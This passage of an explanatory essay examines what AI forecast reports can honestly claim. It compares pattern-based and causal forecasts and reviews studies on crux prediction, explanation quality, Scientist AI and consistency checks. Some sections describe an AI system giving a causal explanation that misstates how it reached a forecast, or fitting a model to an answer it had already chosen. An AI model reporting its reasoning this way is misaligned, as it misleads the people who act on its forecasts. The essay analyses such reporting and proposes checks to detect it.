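A third copy could learn to forecast from the overall resemblance between cases, so that changing any one detail of a case has little effect on the forecast. A translation would describe the resemblance and name neither the talks nor the cargo as the cause. If the third copy's explanation still cites the talks as the cause, it is plausible but doesn't describe how the copy made its forecast.

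## What a forecast report can claim in each case

Someone who has to act on a forecast needs to know the probability, its basis and assumptions, what new information would change it, and whether it would still hold if somebody acted on it. Reports of AI forecasts rarely cover all of this.

Astral Codex Ten published a forecast that FutureSearch's system made in five minutes for $8. The system gave a 7% chance that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040, a goal related to a new philanthropic project. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The report cited 212 sources and listed four obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's schedule is tight, people may not bother to prevent a mild illness, and nobody routinely measures how often Americans catch colds.

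A donor would still struggle to use this report. It describes a chain of requirements that must all be met but gives no probability for any of them, so she can't tell which one to fund. Better measurement would make it easier to show that colds had halved, but it wouldn't prevent any colds. The report also calls the goal extremely ambitious "without transformative AI acceleration", so it's unclear whether the 7% includes the chance of such acceleration.

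### What patterns and causal models can supply

A pattern-based representation and a causal model can both supply a probability. They differ in what else a forecaster can truthfully report.

| What the reader needs | From patterns | From a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | How often the outcome followed in similar cases | The causes, their probabilities and their effects |
| Assumptions | The new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter | The model includes the right causes, links and numbers |
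| What would change it | Details that make the case resemble a different set of past cases | News about any variable in the model |
| Whether it holds if someone acts | Unknown, unless the record includes similar actions | The model gives an answer, which is right if the model is |

A report of the barometer forecast from patterns might read:

> The chance of a storm is 72%. Storms followed on 2,315 of the 3,200 earlier days when the barometer read low. We make no claim about what causes storms, but we assume that the barometer works as it did then, that the climate is the same and that nobody has moved the needle.

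From the causal model, it might read:

> The chance of a storm is 72%. The barometer's low reading means that the pressure is probably low (89%). The chance of a storm is 80% when the pressure is low and 10% otherwise. We assume that pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather, and that the reading doesn't affect the weather. If the barometer is faulty and its reading has nothing to do with the pressure, the chance of a storm is 31%.

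A reader can check the second report's arithmetic, since 0.89 × 0.80 + 0.11 × 0.10 is about 0.72. She can also update the forecast. If a second barometer, just as reliable and with independent errors, reads high, the two readings cancel out and the chance of a storm falls to 31%. She can't work this out from the first report unless the record includes days when two barometers disagreed.

For many decisions, the first report is enough. Someone deciding whether to take a boat out needs only the 72%, because her trip affects neither the weather nor the barometer. She needs a causal model if she wants to change the outcome, or if something has changed since the record was made.

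### A causal story attached to a pattern

Suppose the system forecasts from patterns but explains that low pressure is bringing a storm. The explanation is probably true of the weather, and the 72% is well calibrated, but the report is misleading about how the system made the forecast. A reader whose own barometer reads high may leave the 72% unchanged because she thinks the system has already taken the pressure into account.

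The harm is greater when the reader can act on the forecast. In the earlier election example, suppose a system reports the 48% chance of a bad economy after an opposition victory and adds that the opposition's spending plans would frighten investors. A voter will conclude that she can reduce the risk to 32% by keeping the government in office, although the election result makes no difference to the economy. Checking the system's calibration wouldn't expose the mistake, because the economy would go bad after 48% of opposition victories, as forecast.

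### When nobody knows the basis

For most AI forecasts, nobody has tested whether the system used a causal model or patterns. A report can then describe the system's record and behaviour without claiming to know what the forecast rests on. With invented numbers, it might read:

> The system gives a 70% chance of a port strike. In 200 earlier disputes it gave a 65% to 75% chance of a strike, and 138 of them ended in one. It read five articles published before 3 March. Its written reasoning cites the failed pay talks. When we removed the article about the talks and ran the system again ten times, its average forecast fell to 55%. We don't know whether it treats the talks as a cause, so this forecast can't show what reopening them would achieve.

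A better-calibrated probe could improve the 70%, but it wouldn't reveal the basis either.

### Asking what would change the forecast

The easiest way to find out what would change a forecast is to ask the system. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can identify beforehand which factual questions its forecasts will depend on. The paper defines a *crux* as a question on which repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

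The forecasting system predicted 59 games from March Madness, an American college basketball tournament, and 15 events from Metaculus. It made nine forecasts of each game and 30 of nearly every event, all before anyone knew the outcome. Every game forecast drew on the same set of scouting reports, while the system ran separate web searches for each Metaculus forecast.

The researchers then compared the forecasts in pairs and had a model list the cruxes, meaning the factual questions on which the two forecasts disagreed. Separately, they asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any forecasts. In the main basketball test, GPT-5.4-nano did all these tasks. For Metaculus, GPT-5-nano made the forecasts, GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes and GPT-5.4-mini extracted the actual ones.

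For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers (made its opponents lose the ball 23 times) in an earlier game.

Reber and colleagues compared the lists by taking up to 25 questions from each and grouping those that the same answer would settle. They calculated the share of groups with questions from both lists, then recalculated it after shuffling the labels showing which list each question came from. They did the same with cruxes that a model extracted from a single forecast.

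| Source of the cruxes | Overlap with the actual cruxes | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted beforehand, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Predicted beforehand, Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| One forecast, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| One forecast, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes overlapped with the actual ones less than they would if both lists were random samples of the same questions. This baseline is demanding, since a list of irrelevant questions would have almost no overlap. The model did better than that, but it mostly named different questions from the ones that divided its forecasts. Three openly available models, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, also fell below this baseline for basketball.

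One partial explanation for the Metaculus result is that the model predicting the cruxes had only the question, while the forecasts used articles from the web. This can't explain the basketball result, because there the model had all the scouting reports. Vague wording doesn't fully explain it either. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the gap between the actual and shuffled overlap shrank by about a third, but only because the shuffled overlap fell.

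A forecaster who wants these questions therefore has to run the system repeatedly and compare the results. In basketball, a single run covered only 28.6% of the actual cruxes. Even a complete list would leave out some of what could change the forecast. If all nine forecasts assume that a star player is fit, his fitness isn't a crux, even though news of an injury might change every forecast. The method also relies on what the system writes, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the answer to a crux would change the forecast.

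### Which explanations accompany accurate forecasts

The largest study of whether readers can judge a forecast by the quality of its explanation used explanations written by people. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o rated each one for 60 patterns of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

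Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations, while statistical reasoning, such as working out how often similar events had happened, appeared in only 19%. Causal reasoning did not indicate greater accuracy. In the models that combined all the patterns, it had a small negative weight, and statistical reasoning had a tiny positive one.

The best sign of accuracy was a probability that matched the explanation, such as a low probability for an event the forecaster described as unlikely. Concrete detail and attention to the deadline were also associated with accuracy, while extreme confidence, oversimplification and one-sided use of evidence were associated with inaccuracy. A score combining these patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying poor forecasts than at identifying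 the best ones.

Other forecasters had also rated 5,190 of the explanations. Their ratings correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's combined score. The forecasters rated longer explanations higher, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human raters because, unlike GPT-4o, they didn't see each forecast's probability and so couldn't tell whether it matched the explanation. In a second study with different forecasters and questions, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's ratings did (0.19 against 0.16), but they were worse at predicting forecasters' average accuracy.

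Karvetski and colleagues found that people normally justify a forecast with a causal explanation, whether or not the forecast is good. They didn't test explanations written by AI systems, which might be detailed and well organised even when the forecast is poor.

### Forecasters built around an explicit model

Developers can build a system that has to calculate its forecasts from stated parts, instead of trying to discover what a forecast is based on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One component would generate causal theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate probabilities.

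*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the two components of a later design the Explainer and the Predictor. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on a question, such as "the pressure is low." The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how likely the outcome would be if that statement were true. The system can then average over the possibilities, as in the sum that gives 72% for the barometer.

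The system can return the statements along with its answer. Training penalises probabilities that don't fit together, so it should penalise an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. For example, the Predictor would be penalised if it gave 89%, 80% and 10% for the parts but 95% for a storm.

The design also separates facts from claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the training data would record a contested claim as something a particular person said, and the Predictor would estimate whether it was true. A newspaper report that pay talks had collapsed would therefore count only as evidence about the talks. This might protect the system from false articles like the one that misled the forecasting model in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment.

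A causal model can also include the forecast itself. If a trusted system publishes a 5% chance of a bank run, depositors may stay calm and the forecast may prove correct. A forecast of 90% could also prove correct, because it may lead depositors to rush to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues would treat publication as an intervention and predict its effects. When several forecasts would each prove correct, a separate program would choose between them using rules that people can inspect.

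The proposal is still largely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. They also accept that the Predictor might have beliefs it can't express as statements, so the system would only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Consistency doesn't show that the causal model is right, either. The mistaken graph in which the needle changes the pressure gives the same 89%, 80% and 72%, and it would incur no penalty. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system can't work out the correct causal model without acting or making causal assumptions. Bengio and colleagues intend to include data from medical studies and other people's experiments. This would help, but the system would still depend on somebody having run the right experiment.

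### Checking whether the parts add up

Anyone can run this consistency check on an existing language model. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a broken machine. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. He then compared the first answer with the probability implied by the others.

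The two answers differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent model, the average gap was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. The models were almost always consistent on a few questions about interventions, but those prompts supplied a full table of counts that included the common cause.

A large gap between the direct answer and the answer from the parts was a useful warning. For every model, the direct answers with the largest gaps were, on average, at least twice as far from the truth as those with the smallest. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, the answer from the parts was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku the direct answer was more accurate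 on average.

The researcher in Potash's test named the possible causes in advance. A system making a real forecast would have to choose them itself, and its probabilities could be perfectly consistent even if it omitted the most important cause.

### What an explicit model may cost

Ordinary software can also do the calculation. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a fixed probabilistic model combines a starting probability with *likelihoods*, which are estimates of how well each piece of evidence fits each outcome. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that names the hidden factors in a situation and writes a program relating them. Running the program gives the probabilities. With either method, a reader can change an input and see the effect on the result.

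These calculations can go wrong when pieces of evidence are related. Suppose the chance of a port strike is 20% before any news. Failed pay talks are three times as likely when a strike is coming as when one isn't, and cargo diversions are twice as likely. A program that treats the two as independent multiplies the starting odds of 0.25 by 3 and then by 2, which gives odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance. But if shipping firms divert cargo only because they have read about the talks, the diversions add no new evidence and the chance should be 43%. A language model that processes all the evidence together might adjust for this without the adjustment appearing in its output.

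*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system that searches the web and, after each step, has a language model update a short summary containing a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. This method was more accurate than an explicit calculation that used likelihoods estimated by the model.

Keeping the summary raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, and made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. Murphy measured accuracy on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Writing down evidence in an organised way can therefore help a forecaster, even if calculating the answer from it doesn't. But a list of evidence isn't a causal model, and asking language models for causal graphs didn't improve their forecasts in the WorldReasoner study.

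Whether the loss of accuracy is worth it depends on the reader. A trader who makes hundreds of small bets can judge a system by its profits and has little reason to inspect each forecast. A minister deciding whether to intervene in a strike sees only one outcome, and she needs to know what her intervention would change. A report for her could give both the system's direct forecast and the figure from its explicit model. If the two differ widely, she knows before the strike deadline that at least one is wrong.

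### A model written after the answer

A system can also choose its answer first and then write a model that produces it. Suppose it has settled on a 7% chance that colds will halve. It could explain this with either set of numbers below, where each probability assumes the earlier requirements are met.

| Requirement | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents an effective way to prevent colds | 10% | 90% |
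| It is ready in time | 90% | 90% |
| Enough people use it | 90% | 10% |
| Researchers can measure the fall | 90% | 90% |
| All four | 7% | 7% |

The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but the first would lead a donor to fund laboratory research, while the second would lead them to fund ways to get people to use the result. If the system chose the numbers to produce 7%, neither version gives the donor a reason to prefer one project to the other.

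Making the program's output the official forecast doesn't rule this out, because the system could still adjust the inputs until it got the answer it had already chosen. Researchers could check by asking for each input in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the final question. If the system puts the chance of effective prevention at 10% when explaining its 7% forecast, but at 40% when asked about prevention alone, it probably fitted the model to the answer.
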